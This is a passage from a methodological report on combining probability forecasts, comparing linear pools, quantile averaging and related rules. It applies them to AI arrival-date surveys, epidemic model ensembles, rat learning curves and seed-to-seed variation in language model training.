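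Quantile averaging can also hide a jump unless the survey asks when the jump will happen. Suppose the original five forecasters, each certain of their date, expect growth of 2% a year before AI arrives and 30% afterwards. If a survey asks them about growth in 2035, three will answer 30% and two will answer 2%. Quantile averaging then averages growth rates instead of dates and gives 18.8% at every probability, which none of them expects. The linear pool shows the disagreement, giving a 60% chance of 30% growth and a 40% chance of 2% growth.

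### Rival futures and noisy readings

Howerton and colleagues argue that the choice of rule should depend on why the forecasts differ. The linear pool keeps the differences between forecasts, on the assumption that each forecast describes a possible future and any of them might turn out to be right. Quantile averaging assumes that the forecasts are noisy estimates of a single distribution, so their differences are errors that should cancel out.

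In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight at a competition and found that their average was remarkably close to the truth (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022, *Forecast combinations*). Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled. A guess halfway between two others was also reasonable.

Tests of AI models can have the same structure. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives an example in which two runs measure how often a model fails at a kind of task. It fails 12 times out of 20 in the first run and 18 out of 20 in the second. If we assume before each run that every failure rate is equally likely, each run gives a distribution for the true rate. The logarithmic pool of the two is exactly the distribution that 15 failures out of 20 would have given. A linear pool would instead treat the two results as competing descriptions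 of the model.

Some disagreements have no sensible midpoint. Howerton and colleagues simulated an outbreak among 1,000 people and combined the predictions of four models. Two assumed that immunity lasts, and two that it wears off after 26 weeks on average. If immunity lasts, there can be at most 1,000 cases. If it wears off, the disease either dies out after the first wave or keeps circulating and causes 1,500 to 2,000 cases over the year. The linear pool kept a peak between 1,500 and 2,000 cases. Quantile averaging moved that peak to between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that was unlikely under either assumption. The linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

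The results were different for the largest number of new cases in a week. Immunity had little effect on this number, and the models differed mainly in their assumptions about how fast the disease spread. Quantile averaging scored better on 54% of the outcomes, and on 71% when the true speed was the average of the models' assumptions. Neither rule is best for every question, but these percentages don't measure how often each rule would score better in real epidemics, because the authors chose the possible truths themselves.

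Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether better AI can keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of chips, a dispute that resembles the one about immunity. If it can, Kokotajlo's early dates are more plausible, and if it can't, Erdil's later ones are. Averaging their dates would give a year that fits neither account well. Two forecasters who agree about how AI research works but estimate slightly different growth rates from the same data are more like Galton's guessers.

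Both kinds of disagreement can exist on one panel. Howerton and colleagues suggest that forecasts may fall into groups with similar assumptions, which would call for one rule within each group and another between groups. Suppose the forecasters who named 2027, 2029 and 2032 share one theory of AI progress, and those who named 2038 and 2050 share another. Quantile averaging within each group gives about May 2029 for the first and the start of 2044 for the second. A linear pool weighted by group size then gives a 60% chance of a jump in 2029 and a 40% chance of one in 2044. This result is easier to grasp than five steps and still shows that the panel is divided. But grouping the forecasts this way requires knowing the reasons behind them, which Howerton and colleagues warn may not be available.

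If the differences between forecasters are only noise, the linear pool exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes, which could lead a government to do more than it needs to. Quantile averaging understates that chance when the forecasters have described rival futures, and could leave the government unprepared.

### Why a linear pool tends to be too wide

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, over many forecasts, things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that if several calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, their linear pool is *overdispersed*, or too wide, so outcomes fall near its middle more often than its probabilities imply.

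Each outcome Y falls at some percentile of each forecaster's distribution. For a calibrated forecaster, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100 in the long run. The pool's percentile is the weighted average of the forecasters' percentiles, because F(Y) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(Y). This average varies less than the individual percentiles unless they always move together, so the pool's percentiles bunch around 50.

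Suppose that an arrival date depends on two independent, normally distributed influences of equal size, and that one forecaster knows the first exactly and the other knows the second. Both forecasters can be perfectly calibrated, but the middle 80% of their linear pool would contain the true date 96% of the time, and the middle 80% of their quantile average would contain it 93% of the time. Both ranges are too wide because neither method accounts for each forecaster knowing something the other doesn't.

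The logarithmic pool can sometimes combine evidence that different experts hold separately. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing, and gives that bed a probability of 0.04%, dividing the rest equally between the other two. A second expert does the same after checking the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the linear pool gives that only a 50% chance, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%. Neyman also reports that the logarithmic pool typically does better than the linear pool on real forecasts.

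Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) argued for quantile averaging in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They proved that it always gives the same mean as the linear pool but a lower variance, which helps if the linear pool is too wide. They tested both rules on professional forecasters' predictions of US economic growth and inflation. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow.

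A narrower forecast is better only if it still contains the truth often enough, and experts are often overconfident. When their ranges are too narrow, the extra width of a linear pool can correct for this, which Gneiting and Ranjan think helps explain why linear pools work so well in practice. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which experts had given probability ranges. In 28 of them, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the quantile average was accurate. Results from other fields are mixed. Taylor and Meng cite studies of electricity prices, some favoring the linear pool and some favoring quantile averaging, and a study of wave heights that found little difference between the two.

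Taylor and Meng propose a compromise that averages the curves along an angled line. A horizontal line gives quantile averaging, and a vertical line gives the linear pool. They use past results to choose the best angle. In their example with two well-separated normal distributions, the combined forecast has two peaks only when the line is within about five degrees of vertical. At most angles, then, the compromise would hide a division of opinion as thoroughly as quantile averaging does.

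### Pooling forecasts of when something will happen

In their study of forecasts for the first hard freeze of autumn, Cunen and colleagues tested several rules for combining forecasts of dates. Two of the rules added settings to an averaging method that could correct forecasts that were too wide, too narrow or consistently early. The *beta pool* calculates the ordinary linear pool and then adjusts the shape of the resulting curve. The *Gaussian pool* converts each probability into a position on a normal curve, averages the positions, shifts and stretches the result, and converts it back into a probability.

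They first tried the rules on simulated weather, in which each of two sources had information the other lacked. The linear pool's forecasts were too wide, as Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem implies. The beta and Gaussian pools corrected this when fitted to 1,000 past years, but with only 20 years, their standard versions overcorrected and gave forecasts that were too narrow.

In forecasts of real freezes at 103 places in and around Norway, the plain linear pool did best once the researchers had adjusted the temperature forecasts for known biases. Its average error score was 0.0723 (lower is better), against 0.0748 for the better of the two weather models alone. The standard beta and Gaussian pools scored 0.0760 and 0.0762, worse than that single model. The researchers had only 19 past years of data to fit these pools' three settings. On the unadjusted forecasts, which had larger biases, the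 beta pool beat the linear pool.

This result suggests that it will be hard to fix a panel's forecasts of AGI with a better formula, because the corrections need a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and AGI will arrive for the first time only once. Forecasts of smaller AI milestones could provide that record, but only if forecasters make the same sorts of mistakes about those milestones as they do about AGI.

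Cunen and colleagues also tried *hazard blending*. A hazard is the probability that an event happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. The method combines the forecasters' hazards at each date, subtracts each combined hazard from 1, and multiplies the results to get the probability that the event still hasn't happened. For the five forecasters, the combined hazard is 1/5 in 2027, 1/4 in 2029, 1/3 in 2032, 1/2 in 2038 and 1 in 2050. The probability that the event still hasn't happened therefore falls to 4/5, 3/5, 2/5, 1/5 and 0 at those dates, which is the same staircase as the linear pool gives.

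The two rules differ when a forecaster looks only a limited distance ahead, because they imply very different things about later years. Suppose the person who named 2050 had said "not before 2035" and given no view on later years. Hazard blending would count this person until 2035 and then drop them. By 2038 the only remaining forecaster expects the change that year, so the combined curve reaches 100%. Treating the same answer as "never" would stop the curve at 80%. Surveys that ask only about the next ten years therefore need to distinguish "not by then" from "never".

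### The linear pool as a probability

The strange results of the other rules are easier to see in single years. All five forecasters give the change no chance of happening in 2035, yet quantile averaging makes it certain to happen that year. The median gives contradictory results. If a survey asked the five for the probability of arrival in each year, the median answer would be zero for every year, since no more than one of them expects it in any given year. But on the median of their cumulative curves, AI is certain to have arrived by 2032.

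The linear pool avoids both problems. It gives no probability to anything that every forecaster rules out, and its probabilities for separate years add up to its cumulative curve. It also gives the same answer however a survey divides up the possibilities, a property statisticians call coherent marginalization. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that the logarithmic pool lacks this property.

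Suppose one forecaster gives probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4% to AGI arriving before 2030, in the 2030s, and later or never, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20% (the numbers come from one of Neyman's examples). The logarithmic pool gives a 75% chance of AGI before 2030. If the forecasters had been asked only whether AGI would arrive before 2030, the logarithmic pool would have given about 68%. The linear pool gives 67.5% in both cases.

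The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool for someone who must rely on experts without knowing which to trust. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 3.2%. Averaging the probabilities, as the post recommends, gives 5.5%. The average is exactly right if one expert has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be the one who does. It can be wrong if the two have different evidence, as the experts looking under the beds did.

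Gneiting and Ranjan use "coherent" in a stricter sense. They call a rule for combining forecasts coherent only if it can produce the best possible forecast from what the forecasters report, when each has made ideal use of their own information. The linear pool doesn't meet this definition. Its probabilities are consistent with one another, but they may be less accurate than the forecasters' combined knowledge would allow.

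If the five forecasters' knowledge overlaps only partly, a better rule might give 50% or 70% for 2035 instead of the linear pool's 60%. Each figure would still be the probability that the overnight change has happened, not a share of the work.

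## The same effect in epidemic forecasts, learning curves and AI training runs

Researchers seldom collect the individual trajectories behind a combined AI forecast, so it is hard to tell how much the combined curve differs from them. But epidemiologists have thousands of simulated epidemics, psychologists have trial-by-trial records of individual animals, and some machine-learning researchers have hundreds of training runs of the same model, so they can compare the combined curve with the individual ones.

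### An epidemic with a known peak and an unknown start

Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* with an imaginary island called Transmithaca. A virus is spreading in the outside world, and the island's million isolated inhabitants know everything about it except when it will arrive. Their epidemiologists simulate the same epidemic many times, changing only the start date. For each day, they report the median number of people infected across the runs and a band of percentiles around it. Based on these summaries, the islanders prepare for 2,000 to 3,000 infections at the peak, but every run peaks above 4,000.

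The summary is too low because no run stays near its peak for long. The 75th percentile can reach 4,000 only if a quarter of the runs are at or above 4,000 on the same day. If each run spends 10 days above that level and the start dates are spread evenly across 100 days, about a tenth of the runs are above 4,000 at any one time, so the 75th percentile stays below it. Averaging over start dates flattens a peak for the same reason that it flattens a jump, but here the percentiles hide the peak as well.

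Percentiles work better for permanent jumps. If five forecasters expect the same overnight jump on different dates, their curves never cross, so every percentile curve also jumps overnight. Juul and colleagues note that date-by-date percentiles are accurate when each curve keeps the same rank throughout, but can be very inaccurate when curves cross. Epidemic curves cross because they come down again. AI trajectories would cross if one forecaster expected a slow takeoff from 2028 and another an abrupt one in 2033, or if some expected a boom to end in a slump.

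The effect also appears in COVID-19 forecasts that Juul and colleagues helped make for the Danish government. One set of 500 simulated epidemics projected daily hospital admissions from May 5 to October 1, 2020, on the worst-case assumption that Danes would stop social distancing. In 67% of these runs, the peak was above the 75th percentile for its day. The figure was 54% in a set with moderate assumptions and 38% in a set with optimistic ones. If the curves had never crossed, it would have been 25% in all three. A hospital manager who used the 75th percentile as a cautious estimate would have expected too few admissions on the busiest day in two-thirds of the worst-case runs.

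Summaries of this kind were standard practice during the pandemic. *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* combined projections from several modelling teams, which each supplied 23 percentiles for every week. The researchers pooled these week by week, dropping the highest and lowest model at each point. To judge how severe the resurgence would be in each state, they divided the peak of the combined median by the highest incidence of the previous winter. The winter figure was the peak of an actual epidemic, but the projected figure was the highest weekly median. If the simulated epidemics peaked in different weeks, this comparison would have made the coming wave look too mild.

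### Summaries that keep whole curves

Juul and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which treat each trajectory as a unit. One is the *curve box plot*, which shows the region covered by the most typical curves. In its simplest version, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw some of the simulated curves at random, for example 50 out of 500.
2. Find the envelope of this sample, meaning the area between its lowest and highest values on each day.
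3. Give a point to every curve in the full set that stays inside the envelope from start to finish.
4. Repeat with new random samples (the Danish example used 100) and add up the points.
5. Rank the curves by their points and shade the envelope of the top half.

Since the shaded area contains whole curves, it also contains their peaks. A less strict version gives a curve some credit for each day it spends inside the envelope, and later days can count for less. In one of the Danish plots, the credit halved every seven days, which suits planners who care most about the next few weeks. Curves can also be ranked by a single feature. If peak height matters most, the most central curve is the one with the median peak.

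How the curves are ranked can determine whether a sudden change appears on the chart. Juul and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a curve to stay inside the envelope throughout penalizes curves with unusual shapes. If a fifth of a panel's AI trajectories contained an abrupt takeoff and the rest rose slowly, the abrupt ones might all fall outside the central half.

An envelope can also allow trajectories that no forecaster expects. The three middle forecasters in the five-forecaster example expect overnight jumps in 2029, 2032 and 2038. Their envelope is a box running from 2029 to 2038, inside which AI's share of the work could be anything from 0 to 1, so a steady nine-year rise would also fit. Anyone using such a chart for AI forecasts would need to draw at least a few individual trajectories on top of it.

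The other remedy is to decide which event matters and count the curves that contain it. If all the curves are equally likely and half of them include 20 consecutive days with at least 300 new hospital patients, the probability of that event is 50%. If some curves are more likely than others, each counts in proportion to its probability. In the Danish projections, the chance of even one day with 200 or more new patients was below 50%, and the chance of 40 consecutive days with at least 400 was below 1%.

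This method is easy to apply to AI takeoff. Someone with a set of trajectories for world output could run Paul Christiano's doubling test on each one. The probability of a fast takeoff is the share of trajectories in which output doubles within one year without first having doubled over four years. This works even if the takeoffs come decades apart.

### What weekly percentiles leave out

In mid-2022 the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub stopped asking modelling teams for weekly percentiles and began asking each team for up to 100 complete simulated trajectories. In *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used these trajectories to measure what the old format would have lost. They took 5,920 trajectories of weekly cases or deaths in Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, which five teams had produced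 under four vaccination scenarios. They then converted the trajectories into percentiles and compared the two formats.

In 10% of the trajectories, the total for the projection period exceeded the total for the preceding year. This figure couldn't be calculated from the weekly percentiles, because adding up the 90th percentile for each week doesn't give the 90th percentile of the total. A run with many cases in October may have few in January. Percentiles also gave no reliable estimate of the size or timing of peaks, for the reason the Transmithacans discovered.

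Sherratt and colleagues also compared ways of combining the teams' results. A linear pool built from the weekly percentiles gave nearly the same range of outcomes as pooling the trajectories directly. Taking the median across teams at each percentile, a close relative of quantile averaging, gave a similar central estimate but a much narrower range. The result no longer showed the high winter incidence that some models projected for Spain or the repeated waves that some projected for Belgium.

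The narrowing could be severe. In *Characterising information loss due to aggregating epidemic model outputs*, a 2023 preprint of the same study, Sherratt, Srivastava and colleagues compared the top of the range meant to contain 98% of outcomes under different combining rules. For Spain, it averaged 1,016 weekly cases per 100,000 people when they pooled trajectories, and 173 when they took the median of the teams' percentiles. The combining rule caused this nearly sixfold gap, since the linear pool used the same weekly percentiles and avoided it. The information about peaks and totals is lost earlier, when each team reduces its runs to percentiles, and no combining rule can recover it.

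Trajectories stay useful after the forecast date because they can be reweighted as real data comes in. The researchers weighted each trajectory by one divided by its average error so far, and updated the weights every week for up to 29 weeks. By mid-December 2022, the trajectories in which Spain's incidence stayed high all winter had little weight. In some cases this ruled out whole epidemic shapes, though the combined forecast typically kept its range of plausible outcomes. Lifland and colleagues did something similar for AI when they kept only the runs of their model that agreed with METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

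### How animals learn

Psychologists have argued about averaging for much longer. In the 1930s Krechevsky insisted that researchers could learn about an organism's behavior only by studying it as an individual. In 1956 William Estes warned that the same average curve could come from an infinite variety of individual curves. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts this warning and applies it to people learning to sort things into categories. Each person may discover the rule suddenly, but at a different moment. The group's average then looks like gradual learning, because it mixes people who have found the rule with people who haven't.

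The best-known modern version of the argument comes from Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004), whose work Harris (2011) discusses in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*. They studied conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts something such as food. On their account, the animal gathers evidence about the signal and starts responding, suddenly and at full strength, only when the evidence passes a threshold. In records of individual animals from several kinds of conditioning experiment, they found that responses appeared more abruptly than gradual theories of learning predict.

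Group data alone could not have settled the matter. In the traditional theory, each trial closes a fixed fraction *k* of the gap between what the animal has learned so far, V, and the most it can learn, λ:

ΔV = k(λ − V).

If *k* is 2%, every animal has reached 64% of its maximum after 50 trials. If learning is instead instantaneous, and an animal that hasn't yet learned has a 2% chance of doing so on each trial, then after 50 trials 64% of the animals have learned everything and the rest have learned nothing. The group average is again 64%. Both theories predict an average of 1 − 0.98ᵗ of the maximum after any number of trials *t*, so even a perfectly smooth group curve is no evidence that individuals learn gradually.

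Harris then tested the question with individual rats. For 18 days, each rat heard or saw a 30-second signal 20 times a day, always followed by a food pellet. Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray during the signal and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it. The group average followed a smooth exponential curve almost perfectly. Harris then fitted each rat's 360 trials separately with a flexible curve that could be a gradual rise or a near-vertical step, depending on its settings.

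On average, the 22 rats took 129 trials, or more than six days, to go from 10% to 90% of their final response rate. Estimating their baseline activity in a different way reduced this to 97 trials, which is still gradual. Individual rats took between 7 and 357 trials, so a few learned fairly abruptly, but most did not. In 2008, Kehoe and colleagues had found similarly continuous growth in the blinking responses of individual rabbits. In these experiments, the smooth average roughly matched how the typical animal learned.

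Harris also found a flaw in one of the methods meant to fix the problem with averaging. Earlier researchers had located the trial on which each rat's behavior changed most sharply, lined up the records at that trial, and then averaged them. The averaged curve had a dramatic jump, which seemed to confirm that learning was sudden. Harris got the same jump from his own rats. He then applied the procedure to simulated rats that learned smoothly but whose responses varied randomly from trial to trial, and got a jump of almost the same shape. The procedure selects large differences between neighboring trials, and in noisy data many of these are due to chance. Lining them up makes the chance differences add together instead of cancelling out.

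The same mistake would be easy to make with AI test scores. Someone could align the scores for each of many abilities at their largest one-step improvement, then average them. The average would contain a jump even if every ability had improved smoothly and the scores were just noisy. Looking at individual curves removes errors from averaging but can introduce others. Estes later examined this tradeoff in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits* (Estes and Maddox, 2005).

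Whether learning looks sudden can also depend on what the experimenter measures. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) reviews experiments in which mice had to lick a spout after one tone and hold back after another. When correct licks earned water, the mice improved slowly and at very different rates. On some trials mixed in with no water available, they told the tones apart much earlier in training. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the mice learned the difference quickly and in similar ways, but took longer to use that knowledge consistently.

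AI could follow a similar pattern, with a capability arriving abruptly and its use spreading through the economy over years. A forecast of gradual economic impact would then be correct, but readers could infer little from it about how quickly the capability arrived.

Moore and Kuchibhotla also point out that averaging can hide a jump within a single animal's record. If a mouse's performance rises sharply halfway through a day's session, a chart of daily averages spreads the change over several points. Annual economic growth figures would similarly blur an abrupt change in AI, even if the forecaster were certain of its date.

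### Training the same model hundreds of times

A language model's internal settings start as random numbers, and the model is trained on its data in a random order. Researchers control both with a number called a *random seed*, so they can repeat a training run and change only the seed. Most charts of how an ability grows with model size show a single run at each size, and some of these charts contain sudden jumps, which researchers call *emergent abilities*. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) did between 80 and 250 training runs at each setting to see what a single run might not show.

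In one experiment, they taught small models addition and tested them on longer sums than any they had seen in training. They used 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two distinct groups, one that could do the longer sums fairly well and another that mostly failed. The average score combines the two:

average score = (share of runs that succeed × their average score) + (share that fail × their average score).

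As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score. But the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size. Someone who trained one model at each size would probably have seen a sudden breakthrough, but anyone looking only at the averages would have seen steady progress and might not have guessed that the runs were split between low and high scores.

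Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, using sentences that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler, wrong one. They then tested the models on new sentences to see which rule each had learned. In one setting, most models with three layers scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers learned the correct rule and scored 100%, while some learned the wrong one and scored 0%. If seven in ten models score 100% and the rest score 0%, the average is also 70%, even though no individual model is right 70% of the time.

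The pattern also appeared beyond tiny models trained from scratch. The team took an existing language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), reset some of its final layers at random 80 times, and trained each version on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When 5% of the mixture was questions, nearly all versions scored close to zero on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, because they didn't give answers in the required format. At 10%, the versions split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better, so much of the improvement came from learning to answer with a letter.

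Some researchers think emergent abilities are an illusion produced by all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no marks to a sum with one wrong digit. Zhao and colleagues checked this by also measuring the probability the models gave to the correct answers, which can vary continuously. The runs still formed separate groups on this measure, although they formed a single smooth cluster on the ordinary training objective. Overall progress can therefore look smooth even when runs divide sharply on a particular skill.

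These results support the point about averages, but they complicate the idea that individual curves show what is really happening. In a counting task, one random seed produced a sudden jump as models grew and another produced a steady rise. But reusing a seed creates no meaningful link between models of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws, whereas a rat's learning curve follows one animal. A curve can therefore jump just because one draw came from the failing group and the next from the successful one, even if the chance of success barely changed.

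The one abrupt change in the underlying odds came in the addition task, where highly successful runs suddenly appeared once models had three layers, or two "heads" (parallel processing units) per layer. Most runs did not succeed until models were larger still. A company that trained one model per size could easily have missed the point at which the skill became possible, then mistaken a later lucky run for that point.

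Zhao and colleagues recommend separately predicting the chance that a training run acquires a skill and how well it performs if it does. Training a frontier model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so nobody knows how often the largest models would acquire a skill in some runs but not in others. Outsiders usually see only one run of each model.

### When the shape itself is in dispute

Juul and colleagues designed the island of Transmithaca so that every epidemic there has the same peak. This makes the arithmetic easy to see, but AI forecasters disagree about the shape of takeoff as well as its date. The Danish projections show that date-by-date summaries of serious forecasts can badly understate sudden changes, while Harris's rats show that a gradual average can also come from mostly gradual individuals. Neither result makes an abrupt AI takeoff more likely.

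A survey could test whether a particular panel's gentle curve hides abrupt forecasts by asking each respondent for several complete paths and a probability for each, much as the European hub asked its teams for simulated epidemics. Ten paths from each of 50 respondents would give 500 curves, as many as the Danish worst-case projections contained, and one person could count the abrupt ones in an afternoon.

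## Disagreement in surveys of AI arrival dates, and how to measure it

AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 2,778 published AI researchers took part in the 2023 round. For each milestone, a respondent gives three numbers, which is far less than a complete path. Analysts fit a curve to these numbers, then average the curves of all the respondents. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 answers to measure how much each step affects the result.

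The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (10, 20 and 50 for occupations). For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's median was 20 years for a 50% chance. The second group's median probability was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. The question format alone moved the date for a 50% chance from 2043 to 2063.

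### Three answers and a smooth curve

Earlier analyses fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This distribution covers positive numbers and has at most one peak. It has only two parameters, so it can match any two answers but usually not all three. When it fitted badly, it tended to match two answers closely and miss the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a later arrival from 10% to 0.02%.

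Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that pass through all three points. The average across respondents hardly changed with these curves or with the other families he tried, so the bad fits have little effect on the combined curve.

All these families are smooth, so comparing them can't show what smoothness hides. Suppose a respondent thinks that today's methods will either reach the milestone within ten years or never reach it, in which case better methods will take decades to arrive. They might answer 40% within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 50% within 40. A gamma curve can't represent this because it never goes flat, so it puts some probability in the second decade. It also always approaches 100% eventually, which leaves no room for "never". This smoothing happens before any averaging, so even a thousand respondents who all gave these three answers would produce a gently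 rising curve.

### From the mean to the median

The earlier analyses used a linear pool to combine the fitted curves, averaging the probabilities at each date. Adamczewski used the median instead, partly because other rules failed on the real answers.

Averaging the dates failed because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The logarithmic pool also failed, because at nearly every date many respondents' curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. It worked only with extreme probabilities capped, and the result then depended heavily on the cap. With caps at about 10% and 90%, it roughly matched the ordinary average of the probabilities.

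Taking the median of respondents' probabilities at each date gives the same curve as taking the median of their dates at each probability. For example, the median probability at some date is above 50% when more than half of the respondents' curves have passed 50%, which is also when more than half of their 50% dates have gone by.

| Combined curve for the 2023 round | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
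| All tasks, gamma fits, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma fits, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, exact fits, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The bottom row differs from the others in three ways, so we can't attribute the whole change to the median. But each time Adamczewski compared the median and the mean on the same question, the median started below the mean and later overtook it, so it climbed more steeply. He thought that using the median instead of the mean changed the numbers a good deal, but he had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

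The answers on full automation of labor show why the rules differ so much. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which pulled the mean well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the responses fell into two big clusters, near 0 and near 1. Most respondents thought full automation nearly certain by 2500, but enough still doubted it to hold the mean down. The mean curve takes from 2051 to 2843 to climb from 20% to 80% largely because of these doubters, so the slow climb is not evidence that anyone expects automation to take eight centuries.

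Neither the mean nor the median summarizes two clusters well. The mean for 2100 is a little under 50%, which lies between the clusters. The median falls in whichever cluster is larger. If 51 people in a hundred gave probabilities near 0% and 49 gave probabilities near 100%, the median would be near 0%, and two people changing their minds would move it to near 100%. Opinion on high-level machine intelligence was less polarized, with no strong split at any date.

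Some of the split may come from the question format. Among people who gave probabilities, only about 15% put the chance of full automation within 50 years above 60%. People who named years are therefore probably overrepresented in the cluster whose probability is near 1 by 2080. Adamczewski grants that a purist might call this unstable expert opinion rather than disagreement among experts.

His main recommendation was to show the range of responses. In the bottom row of the table, the median probability for 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of responses runs from 25% to 100%. Earlier charts had shown a narrow band around the average, which a casual reader could mistake for the range of expert opinion. The band was a 95% confidence interval for the mean, and it was narrow because the survey was large.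 A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

Readers of the research literature tend to see even less of the disagreement. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for either form of human-level AI. Six of those seven gave only the earlier, task-based figure.

### More recent dates

The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest. As of January 2026, AI Impacts had not published a newer round, and its latest post about the survey, from October 2025, covered the survey's methods. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its own panel about AGI in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

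Someone who held all these experts' median views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Even odds come later than the published date of 2050 because the published dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel won't recognize AGI this century.

The amount of disagreement also depends on whom a survey reaches. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI loosely characterized them as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Their dates would look close to a consensus compared with the ESPAI answers.

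Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, continuously updates its Community Prediction, which its *Scores FAQ* calls a time-weighted median of users' forecasts, with recent ones given more weight. This description is clearest for yes-or-no questions, where each user gives one probability. On a date question, each user builds a probability distribution from up to five weighted humps, so someone who expects AGI either soon or much later can say so. A median of the users' cumulative curves would mostly follow the larger camp, whereas a linear pool would show both. Anyone using a Metaculus date curve to judge how divided the forecasters are should check whether it is a median or a linear pool.

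Metaculus's Community Prediction can change even when no one changes their mind. In an example from the site, one user forecasts 80%, another 60%, and a third joins a day later with 20%. The Community Prediction starts at 70%, falls to 60% when the third user joins, and falls to 50% when the second withdraws.

### Splitting the variance of a pool

For a linear pool, there is a standard way to separate within-forecaster uncertainty from between-forecaster disagreement.

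Let forecaster *i* have weight wᵢ, a mean date μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and let μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ be the pool's mean. Drawing a date T from the pool amounts to picking a forecaster at random, according to the weights, and then drawing a date from that forecaster's distribution. Once the forecaster is known, the expected squared distance from the pool's mean is

E[(T − μ)²] = σᵢ² + (μᵢ − μ)².

There is no cross term, because T is on average equal to μᵢ. Averaging over the forecasters gives

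pool variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)².

The first sum is the average within-forecaster variance. The other is the variance of the forecasters' means, and measures between-forecaster disagreement.

Suppose two equally weighted forecasters have mean dates of 2030 and 2045, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. The within-forecaster variance is 4. Each mean is 7.5 years from the pool's mean of 2037.5, so disagreement adds a variance of 7.5², or 56.25. The total variance is 60.25, which gives the pool a standard deviation of about 7.8 years. Disagreement accounts for 93% of that variance.

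Now suppose that both forecasters have a mean of 2037.5 and a standard deviation of 7.8 years. Their pool has the same mean and standard deviation as before, but the forecasters now agree completely. If the distributions are normal, the divided pair's pool gives a chance of under 1% that the milestone arrives between 2035 and 2040, while the pool of the pair who agree gives about 25%. A report that stated only the mean and standard deviation would make the two pairs look identical.

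The same method works for the probability that a milestone has arrived by a fixed date. If forecaster *i* gives pᵢ and the pool gives p, the total variance is p(1 − p). It is the sum of the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures the forecasters' own uncertainty, and the variance of the pᵢ, which measures their disagreement. If three forecasters in five say 1 and the other two say 0, the total is 0.24, all of it from disagreement. If all five say 0.6, the total is still 0.24, but it all comes from their own uncertainty. In the ESPAI answers about full automation in 2080 and 2100, much of the variance would be disagreement, because the answers cluster near 0 and 1.

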